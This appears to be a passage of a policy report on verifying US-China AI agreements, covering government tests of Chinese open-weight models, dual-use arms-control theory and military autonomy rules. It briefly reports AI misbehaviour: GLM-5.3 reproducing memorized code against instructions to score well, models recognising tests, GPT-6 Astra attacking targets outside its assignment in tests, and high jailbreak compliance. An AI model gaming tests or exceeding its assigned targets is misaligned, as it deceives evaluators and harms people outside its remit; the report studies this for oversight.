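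Satellites also had legal protection. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's technical means of verification. The United States and China have made no such promise about AI models, so a developer in either country can cut off the other government's access at any time.

### Weights, interfaces and unreleased models

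A tester can learn the most from a model whose weights are published. Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu AI, published the weights of its GLM-5.2 model on 16 June 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how CAISI, as the American testing centre was then called, examined them. Staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran the model on servers they controlled, without sending any questions to Z.ai. They used a compressed version because Z.ai seemed to serve the same one to its customers. To check their setup, they repeated two of the company's own published tests and got matching results.

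A developer cannot monitor, change or take back a downloaded copy of its model. The tester can therefore keep its questions secret and repeat a task as often as its budget allows. Repetition helps when a model succeeds only occasionally. If a model completes an attack in 10 percent of attempts, a tester who tries ten times has a 35 percent chance of seeing only failures (0.9¹⁰). With fifty attempts, that chance falls to about 0.5 percent.

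The tester can also alter the weights to suppress the model's refusals. CAISI did not do this with GLM-5.2, so its results probably understate what a determined attacker could get from the model.

Through a public interface, a tester can observe only the model's behaviour, by sending questions to the provider's computers and reading the answers. The provider can update the model between two tests, add a filter or close the account. It can also record every question, so the tester cannot use classified ones.

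A low score may also reflect only that a model's safeguards made it refuse the tasks. When CAISI compared the hacking ability of leading American models with that of GLM-5.2, it tested versions of the American models without the filters used in the public products. A foreign institute with an ordinary account would get the filtered versions.

Restricted access limited the testing of Kimi K3, a model from another Beijing company, Moonshot AI. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, before that deadline. The two institutes ran only selected tests because of what they called the model's "hosting setup". They had to estimate its overall hacking ability from a single set of 41 tasks, so the margin of error was wider than for other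 models.

An outsider cannot test an unreleased model at all.

### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

President Trump's AI Action Plan of 2025 directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish what it finds. The centre has published far more about these models than about the American models it tests before release.

| Published | Chinese models | American models compared | Main result |
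|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | The best American model solved over 20 percent more software and hacking tasks |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | Behind on hacking and software, close in science and mathematics |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About 8 months behind overall |
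| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Similar to GPT-5.2 of December 2025 overall, and to Opus 4.6 of February 2026 on hacking |
| July 2026, with the British institute | Kimi K3 | The American models best at hacking | Reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, compared with 28.5 |

In the first report, CAISI paid as much attention to safeguards as to ability. When it used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also counted how often models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives, a measure that has little to do with any limit the two countries are likely to agree on.

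In the second report, which model did better depended on the subject. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, solved 40 percent of one set of hacking exercises, while GPT-5 solved 73.5 percent. On a set of mathematics problems, Kimi K2 Thinking was slightly ahead, with 93.1 percent to 91.8 percent.

To combine such different scores, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations. It assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

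p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

and then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. In the DeepSeek V4 Pro report, CAISI converted the abilities into points, with every 200 points tripling a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800, Opus 4.6 got 999 and GPT-5.5 got 1,260. On a task that the DeepSeek model solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about three quarters of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent. The lag in months comes from finding an older American model at the same level. For DeepSeek V4 Pro this was GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier.

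By DeepSeek's own figures, DeepSeek V4 Pro matched American models that were only about two months old. CAISI reproduced one of DeepSeek's results, on a public set of science questions. CAISI and DeepSeek disagreed mostly about which tests to count. CAISI had committed to a set of tests in advance, and some of them, including PortBench, were not public. PortBench requires a model to rewrite a software tool in a different programming language. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 percent on it and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent, although they were only six points apart on the science questions. The Chinese model may have been trained on material like the public tests, or it may be weaker at long programming jobs.

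CAISI's check is the closest thing so far to one government verifying a declaration from the other side. The declaration came from a company and concerned product quality, but the same procedure would work for a state's report about a dangerous ability. CAISI found that the number it checked was accurate but the overall picture was too flattering. A government could mislead a rival in the same way, using only accurate figures, by choosing which tests to report.

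The July reports came closer to what an agreement might cover. On ExploitBench, a public test of how well models turn known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent, compared with 38.1 percent for Opus 4.8, 40.7 percent for GPT-5.5 and 57.2 percent for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, but it never refused to develop an attack when the request was presented as an ordinary technical task.

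Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench but never gained full control of the target. The best American models gained it in about 20 of 41 cases. Kimi K3 did complete the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. If an agreement banned the release of open-weight models that "can" carry out such an attack, the two governments could disagree about whether releasing a model that succeeded once in ten attempts was a violation.

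### The British estimate

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covered only hacking. AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months in its tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

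The estimate combines two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from some that a data analyst might manage to others that need an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of words) per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

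The second kind is the simulated attack that the institutes also gave to Kimi K3. It takes place in a company network of about 20 computers and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro was more than seven months behind on this exercise, because it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not among the best at hacking even then. AISI gives these simulations less weight because it has fewer of them and they lack the defenders and alarms of a real network.

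The gap matters to AISI because defenders with access to the best closed models have roughly that long to repair their systems before attackers can download something similar. AISI does not claim that the gap will last. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both brought unusually large improvements in April 2026, and the July results could not show how soon an open-weight model would match them. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the Chinese models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

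### Would Beijing accept the results?

Beijing has some reason to suspect that American testers want Chinese models to look bad. When CAISI published its first report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described it as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and used it to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. In effect, he was using a government laboratory's results to promote American products. American officials could also want Chinese models to look formidable, since that would strengthen the case for export controls.

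The comparison of safeguards is also open to objection. In the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI compared the public versions of the American models, including any filters their developers had added, with Chinese weights that had no filters. This is the right comparison for someone who downloads the weights and runs them. It is less fair to Z.ai's online service, which may have its own filters, and CAISI acknowledged that testing the Chinese companies' services might give different results.

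The figures for hacking ability look more reliable, because CAISI and AISI both judged GLM-5.2 about equal to Opus 4.6. But the two are partners, and CAISI uses testing software that AISI built, so they could make the same mistakes.

More organisations have tested Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, and their results vary widely. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, NIST, CAISI's parent body, estimated that the model was about four months behind leading American systems at hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports an estimate of six to seven months from Epoch AI, a private research organisation. The government therefore put the Chinese model closer to the American systems than the private researchers did, which makes it less likely that the government simply wanted to belittle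 the model.

Other tests widen the range of results. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12 percent of attempts, close to the 14 percent rate of its own Mythos. The security company Irregular saw GLM-5.3 complete 3 of 13 attack scenarios, while GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical assessment. The Israeli company A Security had models look for flaws planted in web applications built for the test. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found the most, 93 percent, and that GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86 percent. The test included no Anthropic models.

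The best Chinese open-weight models are ahead of some American rivals, level with them or far behind, depending on the test, so a government that wanted a particular answer could find a respectable test to support it.

Memorized code can also distort a result. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 by planting flaws in open-source programs and asking the model to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code memorized during training contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that has memorized the original program can spot the change more easily. Disconnecting the model from the internet does not help, because the memorized code is in its weights. In separate tests, Irregular forbade the model to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so.

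### What China can test

China gets much less from this kind of testing than the United States does. Most Chinese laboratories publish their models' code and weights, according to *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission. The leading American companies keep their best weights secret. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China, so a Chinese institute would have to go through an intermediary and would probably break the provider's terms. Even foreigners with proper accounts lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to those models.

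Chinese researchers can still download American open-weight models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, but these are well behind the best closed models. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk study of July 2025 included foreign models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, has tested domestic models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a July 2025 round that covered 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. CAICT rated nine of them "medium risk" but has withheld the models' names in most of its reported results.

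CAISI's reports on Chinese models may be the best source on closed American models for an official in Beijing. They give the scores of Mythos Preview and other models with the outer safeguards switched off, which no Chinese institute could measure for itself. But the official would have to trust the American government to report those scores accurately.

A dispute over distillation (training one model on another's outputs) is making access even harder. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers at the security company Graphistry suggest that GLM-5.2 may be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, did not respond to Axios. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on distillation.

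Whoever is right, American companies have responded with stronger defences against copying, and these would also hinder an honest tester. Testing a model and copying it look much the same to a provider, because both can involve sending thousands of difficult questions and saving the answers. AISI's 70 short tasks alone could use up to 875 million tokens for one model. Companies also increasingly hide a model's written reasoning because a rival can learn from it, but testers need that reasoning to notice when a model has cheated or recognised a test.

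The imbalance could shrink if Chinese companies became less open. They have commercial reasons to stay open, since free weights have won them users around the world. Luong counts more than 100,000 models that other developers have built on Alibaba's Qwen series. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. If the company had kept the weights private permanently, the world would have been somewhat safer from hackers, but American testers would have lost most of their access.

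### What released models cannot show

A foreign test of a released model comes too late to prevent the release. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 22 days before CAISI finished its assessment. If CAISI had found a forbidden ability, it would have had good evidence of a violation, but nobody could have recalled the downloaded copies. With a closed model, the provider can still withdraw it or change its safeguards after release.

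Testing a released model cannot establish whether the other government carried out the pre-release test it promised. A harmless model will pass the foreign test even if nobody examined it beforehand. If a model turns out to be dangerous, the promised test may never have happened, it may have missed the problem, or officials may have seen the result and allowed the release anyway. The foreign tester cannot tell which of these happened from the model alone. Foreign testing therefore works best for verifying a promise about what released models can do.

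Models that stay inside a company or a government are the largest gap in this testing. They also distort estimates of who is ahead, because those estimates compare release dates. Suppose a Chinese model comes out in June and matches an American one released in February. The measured lag is four months, but if the Chinese laboratory finished its model in January and the American one in February, the Chinese laboratory was a month ahead. American companies hold models back too, so the error can run in either direction.

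This may be why test results have done little to calm American fears. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian notes that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind, yet Americans still describe China as catching up or even winning. Some suspect that the tests miss something or that China has a secret advantage, and no test of a published model can rule that out. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need to feel comfortable slowing down, nobody had a clear answer.

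## Why does dual-use software make violations hard to define and detect?

Even a rival that could examine every model in a country, released or not, would have to decide which ones violated the agreement. A hospital's security staff and a military hacking unit can run the same model, and its weights don't show who is using it or why. Vaynman and Volpe built their theory of arms control around the difficulty of telling peaceful from military technology.

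### Distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and Volpe point out that every modern arms control agreement limits something with civilian uses, and many have worked, so calling AI dual-use explains little by itself. They argue that two features of a technology determine how severe the trade-off between transparency and security is.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military activity from civilian activity. It is high when military and civilian equipment look different, are made and deployed differently, and take a long time to convert from one to the other. A battleship, for example, was easy to tell from a freighter by its heavy guns and thick armour. The harder it is to tell the two apart, the more closely a rival has to inspect them.

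Integration is how widely a country's armed forces and economy use a technology. It depends on the range of uses and the cost of each additional unit. Wide use makes inspections riskier for the country that admits them. An inspector at a drone factory may learn about weak points in other drones and how many the country could build in a war, while an inspector at a uranium enrichment plant learns a good deal about that plant but little about the country's tanks.

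| | Military and civilian versions look different | They look alike |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Long-range rockets since 1970: agreements with a mix of monitoring methods | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspections |
| Many uses | Warships: agreements that each side monitored from outside | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006, space weapons since 1970: talks or proposals, but no agreement |

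Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner of this table the "dead zone". There, a rival needs to inspect the other side closely before it can trust an agreement, but allowing that inspection is too risky for the other side.

Vaynman and Volpe checked the theory against 24 technologies. Some changed category over time, making 29 cases, and they count 23 as strong support. Rockets are one technology that changed category. In the mid-1960s the United States wanted to freeze the number of ballistic missiles, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. The United States therefore asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s Soviet missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known pads. American analysts could now tell them apart from a distance, and the United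 States dropped its demand for inspections.

Space weapons became harder to distinguish from civilian spacecraft as spacecraft got better at docking with satellites, because a craft that could repair a satellite could also wreck one. During talks on banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978, Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the Space Shuttle. The Americans considered the shuttle civilian but struggled to find a way to prove it. The talks failed after three rounds. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might solve the problem but would reveal too much about other American satellites.

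The dead zone is the part of the theory that matters most for AI, but it contains only five cases, the fewest of any part. One is modern biology, where states did sign a ban, although without any means of verification. Another is motor vehicles, which perhaps no government much wanted a treaty on. Vaynman and Volpe also left out technologies that merely improve other weapons, such as microprocessors, and they describe AI as an enabling technology. Their warning that attempts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges" is therefore an extrapolation from technologies that differ from it in important ways.

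### Do AI models belong in the dead zone?

With most AI models, military and civilian versions are about as hard to tell apart as they could be for any technology. Both are files of numbers, trained on the same kinds of chips with much the same methods, and the military version may start as a copy of the civilian one. Where a model runs provides slightly more evidence, since armed forces keep some of their computers on bases and closed networks, but they also rent space in commercial data centres. An agency with a copy of a civilian model's weights can convert it to military use in an afternoon by giving it new instructions, whereas rebuilding an airliner as a bomber takes months.

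Integration is also high. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) describes American military uses of AI ranging from finding targets faster to organising maintenance and supplies. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, on military AI. It directs the Pentagon to adapt commercial and open-source AI for military use, according to the office of Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat who has criticised the memorandum. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since announced an Autonomous Warfare Command that would spread drones and robots through all the armed services. Its planners want it to begin operating by October 2027, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). If the command succeeds in spreading these systems, a Chinese inspector checking one American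 AI system could learn about many others.

The theory fits training less well. Copying a finished model costs almost nothing, but only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, which takes buildings full of specialised chips. Frontier training looks more like uranium enrichment than ordinary software in its cost and concentration. Harack and colleagues are accordingly more hopeful about rules for data centres than about rules for weapons. They rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious work. A rule on training would also leave open what an agency later does with the finished weights, especially if it loads them onto a ship or a drone.

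Military rockets became easier to distinguish from civilian ones when armies began to deploy them differently, and the same could in principle happen with AI. If armed forces trained their models from scratch for military tasks and ran them only on separate computers at known sites, outsiders would have more to observe. Adapting commercial models for military use, as the US government now intends, makes military and civilian AI harder to tell apart.

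### How software differs from a weapon

Finding a flaw in a program takes the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it. Defenders often write a working attack to prove that a flaw is real and to test the repair. If two governments banned models with this skill, they would weaken their own defences as well as each other's attacks.

Finding a software flaw involves the same work for defence and attack until the finder either reports the flaw to the software's maker or keeps it for later use. The American government has a formal procedure for choosing between the two, but it usually keeps individual decisions secret. Since 2021 China has required makers of network products to report flaws to the government within 48 hours of learning about them, and Western analysts suspect that intelligence agencies see some of those reports. Inspectors can't learn what either government chose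 to do with a flaw by testing the model that found it.

Model weights are also much harder to track than weapons material. Nuclear inspectors can weigh plutonium, and if eight kilograms (about enough for a bomb) disappear from a plant, the amount they measure no longer matches the records. Copying a file leaves the original in place. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. The owner's computers may log the copying, but a foreign government would see the log only if the owner chose to show it.

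An owner can change a model after the test in ways that matter more than copying it. Further training may add a skill that the testers looked for and didn't find. New tools can raise performance just as much without changing the weights, as GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on the same puzzle games suggest. Removing a filter lets users reach abilities that it had blocked. A hash of the weights would reveal the further training but neither of the other changes.

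A company that supplies a model may have little say in how the armed forces use it. Anthropic wanted its Pentagon contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans, but Hegseth insisted that the company allow every use the Pentagon considered lawful. AP reported that Trump then tried to stop federal agencies from using Anthropic's chatbot, Hegseth sought to label the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. A foreign government seeking the same assurances could not negotiate a contract or go to court.

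### A model passes a civilian test and joins the military

Suppose countries A and B each agree to test every frontier model before its public release, and to block the release of any model that completes a certain simulated network attack in more than 10 percent of attempts. A company in A builds a model that succeeds in 1 of 50 attempts, so A truthfully reports a pass. The table shows what happens to that model in a military agency. It also includes a stricter rule that would apply the 10 percent limit to every version of a model, released or not. The numbers are invented.

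| What happens in A | Does it break the agreement? | Would it break the stricter rule? | Who could tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company releases the tested model | No | No | B, by testing the model itself |
| The company gives the agency a copy of the weights | No | No | The company and the agency |
| The agency trains its copy on records of past intrusions, and the copy now succeeds in 30 of 50 attempts | No, because nobody has released this version | Yes | The agency, if it repeats the test |
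| The agency adds scanning tools and a better memory, and the copy succeeds in 40 of 50 attempts | No | Yes, and the tools alone might be enough if the rule counts them | The agency, if it repeats the test |
| The agency searches its own network, finds a flaw in a common router and keeps it secret | No | The search adds no breach | The agency |
| The agency uses the flaw to enter a power company's network in B and looks around | No | The intrusion adds no breach, because the rule limits ability rather than use | B may find the intruder but probably not the model |

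A complies with the agreement at every step, though B would hardly think so if it knew all the facts. B's negotiators could ask for the stricter rule, which A would break as soon as the agency's training raised the score, but B would have no way to find out. Even the agency would know only if it reran the civilian test, and it might see no reason to.

Under the stricter rule, a government could also make a false declaration honestly. Civilian testers in A have examined the released model but may not have clearance to learn about the other version, so their government could report in good faith that all its models are below the limit. B would have to ask whether the officials who wrote the report could have known about the other version, as well as whether they were honest.

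Negotiators would also need to decide when a changed model becomes a new one. If every change to the weights requires a new test, testers will spend much of their time on trivial corrections. Testing only significant changes would require somebody to judge which ones are significant, and the obvious way to do that is to run the test. Tools pose a harder problem because a program that scans networks for weak points is an ordinary product that companies everywhere use on their own systems, and few governments would want to declare each one they buy.

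The break-in is B's only independent evidence about the agency. B's investigators may trace the intruder to A, much as American security companies traced Chinese hackers before and after the 2015 pledge, but they are unlikely to learn whether a person or a model chose the route through the network. They also can't be sure whether A wanted to read the power company's files or prepare to cut off the electricity in a war, because the same access would serve both purposes.

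### Can anyone check that humans remain in control?

The United States and China have also made promises about how they will use AI, beginning with the Lima statement of November 2024 on human control of nuclear weapons. The Czech news report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An algorithm must not decide on life and death"), from Centrum.cz, presents the statement as a precursor to the wider understanding that Treasury Secretary Bessent described in November 2026.

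The nuclear statement required little change from either government. American policy already required a person to take part in the decision, and no leader is known to want to hand it to a program. Compliance is therefore likely, as with other promises that match a government's own interests, but that doesn't help outsiders confirm it. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass launch orders to its missiles if an attack had wiped out the leadership. The American analyst Bruce Blair described it publicly only in 1993. By most accounts a small crew in a bunker still made the final decision, but outsiders have never fully established how automatic the system was.

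A person can also make the final decision when software has largely determined it. Programs may sort radar and satellite signals, estimate whether an attack is under way, and rank the possible responses before a president has a few minutes to choose one. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm. The Lima statement would not prevent either country from installing a warning system that is much harder to doubt, as long as a person still gives the order.

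The 2026 understanding that people should take part in at least major military operations covers many more decisions but doesn't define them. Centrum.cz asks whether approving the whole operation would be enough, or whether a commander would have to confirm each strike. Even confirming each strike may mean little, because a commander who has to approve 300 targets in an hour has 12 seconds for each, and a program will in effect have chosen most of them. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warns that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make.

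A test of the model would miss nearly all of what determines whether a person must approve a strike. That depends on a setting in the command software, who has the authority to approve, what happens if nobody answers in time, and whether junior officers feel free to overrule the machine. An officer could change the setting from "ask before firing" to "fire unless someone objects" without changing the model's weights, so the model would get the same test score before and after.

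Testing can still uncover one relevant fault, a tendency to exceed instructions, which Astra showed when it attacked targets outside its assignment in some of the British tests. An approval step may not stop a model with this fault. But a good result shows only that the model waits for approval when the surrounding software requires it, not that an army has installed such software or trained anyone to use it.

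Outsiders can seldom read the procedures that contain the relevant evidence. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current practice as a human initiating each action, and describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor them. It adds that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The document is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it, and the latest public edition dates from 2018.

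Chinese officials checking whether Washington was keeping the November understanding would therefore start from an eight-year-old text. American officials have even less to work from, because China's foreign ministry spoke of keeping AI under human control but, as Centrum.cz notes, mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

Observing a weapon in combat might provide more evidence of whether a person approves each shot. If a missile battery responds to a new threat within a tenth of a second, no person approved that shot. A slow response doesn't show that someone did, because an engineer can program a delay. Fast responses also don't always indicate bad intent. Warships have carried guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles since about 1980, because a sailor would react too slowly. If the software in such guns counted as AI, the broader of Bessent's two versions would seem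 to forbid them.

### National reviews of new weapons

The nearest military equivalent of a pre-release test is the legal review, in which armed forces examine how a new weapon will behave in use. The main international rule is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It requires parties that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. China is a party to the protocol. The United States has not joined, but the Pentagon has carried out legal reviews under its own rules since the 1970s.

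The reviewing lawyers ask whether any treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. For an autonomous weapon, they need engineers to tell them how often it mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one, and under what conditions. A weapon that is lawful at sea may be unlawful in a crowded city, so the lawyers may approve it but restrict where soldiers can use it. They judge the weapon by binding law, which probably doesn't include an understanding that two presidents reached in conversation, so a weapon could pass the review and still violate that understanding.

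Article 36 doesn't require states to disclose their reviews, and they rarely do. An enemy who saw a review would learn from the test data what the weapon fails to recognise, and could infer from the restrictions where commanders are likely to hold their fire. Lawyers may also write more frankly if they don't expect their doubts to be quoted in a war crimes trial.

Offices within one government can share reviews more easily. In September 2026 Hegseth signed a memorandum on weapons for shooting down drones. According to the Pentagon's announcement, published in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, it directs the department's components to share completed legal reviews with each other and generally to finish them within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. ExecutiveGov reports in *Hegseth's Memo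 Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* that the memorandum also bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Software makes that condition hard to apply, because an overnight update may change which objects a weapon fires at without changing its appearance, name or serial number.

#### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon also has a policy specifically on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

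Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before troops receive them. The officials look for evidence from realistic tests that the weapon works as intended against an enemy who adapts. They also check that it will stop, or ask for instructions, if it can't stay within the time and place limits set by its commander. The directive requires further testing when engineers change the system. The Arms Control Association describes the review as a test of compliance with the governing principle that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

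The directive permits weapons that choose their own targets, provided that officials are satisfied with the design and the testing, so "appropriate" judgment does not require a person to approve every shot. The United States could therefore follow its own policy fully and still violate the broader version of the November understanding.

Some systems also avoid the senior review. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive still allowed officials to waive reviews in certain cases and left key terms ambiguous. A system's classification depends largely on who selects the target, which is becoming hard to determine. If a program searches a region, picks out forty vehicles and ranks them, and an officer accepts the list, the officer has formally selected the targets, and the missile then fired at them may count as semi-autonomous. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should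 treat such a chain of software, from detection to attack, as a weapon system in its own right. Other governments may define these weapons differently, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon.

The directive would not cover the hacking model in the worked example, because it does not apply to autonomous capabilities in cyberspace. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) that other policies governed those capabilities. The Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Although the rules are public,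 outsiders can't tell how many weapons have been reviewed under them.

The directive may also change soon. NSPM-11, signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered a review every year after that, CSIS reports. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version appeared to be public in early December. A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth with concerns about the risks of a rapid update and asked what would protect troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Beijing might also worry that if it accepts the directive as evidence of human control, it will be relying on a document that Washington plans to reconsider every year without consulting anyone else.

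### Narrower rules

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest managing behaviour rather than limiting capabilities, because others can observe the effects of an action even when they can't see the technology behind it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 took this approach by banning the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, which victims would notice, without forbidding states to make or store them.

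The United States and the Soviet Union took a similar approach at sea. Their warships and aircraft used to harass each other, sometimes causing collisions. In 1972 the two governments agreed that crews would keep their distance, signal their intentions and stop staging mock attacks. The agreement did not limit ships or weapons. Each navy could see violations for itself because they happened to its own ships, and officers from both sides met every year to review complaints. By most accounts, dangerous encounters became less common.

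A rule about behaviour works better if a violation doesn't depend on anyone's purpose. The 2015 pledge prohibited theft for commercial advantage but allowed the same theft for intelligence. A promise to stay out of the computers that control the other side's nuclear forces, for any reason, would avoid that problem, and it would apply whether a person or a model carried out the intrusion. The victim would still have to detect the intrusion and identify the government behind it, and both countries' intelligence agencies would have to give up a target they must find very tempting.

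Human control is harder to make visible, though it might be possible in part. The two governments could promise never to put nuclear weapons on aircraft without a crew. Satellites can show which aircraft a base operates, though not what is in its bunkers. For published models, the rule could specify a task, a set of tools and a number of attempts. Country A would promise not to allow the release of any open-weight model that completes the simulated attack more than 5 times in 50 under those conditions, and Country B could download the model and repeat the test. The rule would not cover the agency's private copy, but a rule that claimed to cover it would not do so in practice either.

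Narrow rules push competition into whatever they leave out, as the 1963 test ban pushed nuclear tests underground. Vaynman and Volpe also acknowledge that when a rule covers behaviour, a state can respond to a violation only after the damage is done. A government may be able to accept that risk for a break-in at a power company, which it can answer with sanctions, but it has much less reason to accept it for an engineered pathogen or a nuclear launch.

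## Can testing keep up with the pace of releases?

Government testers with a prepared set of tests can examine a new model in days or weeks. The American and British institutes published their preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its release, and CAISI finished its longer report on GLM-5.2 in 22 days. Both would have fit within the 30 days that the June order allows. But companies now release models about as fast as one team can examine them, and the most serious known accident of 2026 mainly involved a model that OpenAI used only for internal research.

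### Overlapping reviews

Suppose officials had spent 30 days reviewing each of five models before Anthropic released them between 9 June and 28 September 2026.

| Model | Release | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 10 May to 8 June |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 24 June to 23 July |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 2 to 31 August |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 23 August to 21 September |
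| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 29 August to 27 September |

At least one review would have been under way on 117 of the 141 days from 10 May to 28 September, and three would have overlapped in the last days of August. The reviews add up to 150 days of work, so a team that could handle only one model at a time would have fallen behind even if Anthropic had been the country's only AI company. With the 90-day reviews in the May draft of the order, four would have overlapped from 30 June to 23 July.

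This calendar is hypothetical, because the public does not know which of these models officials reviewed, or for how long. Officials finished the review framework only in August, and in mid-October *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed its coverage as unknown. A review can also be shorter than 30 days, and some of these models probably fall below the classified threshold. Reviewing Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic released on 30 June, would raise the total to 132 days. But the model was much weaker at cybersecurity tasks than Anthropic's Opus models, according to *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (Anthropic, 2026), so officials might have skipped it.

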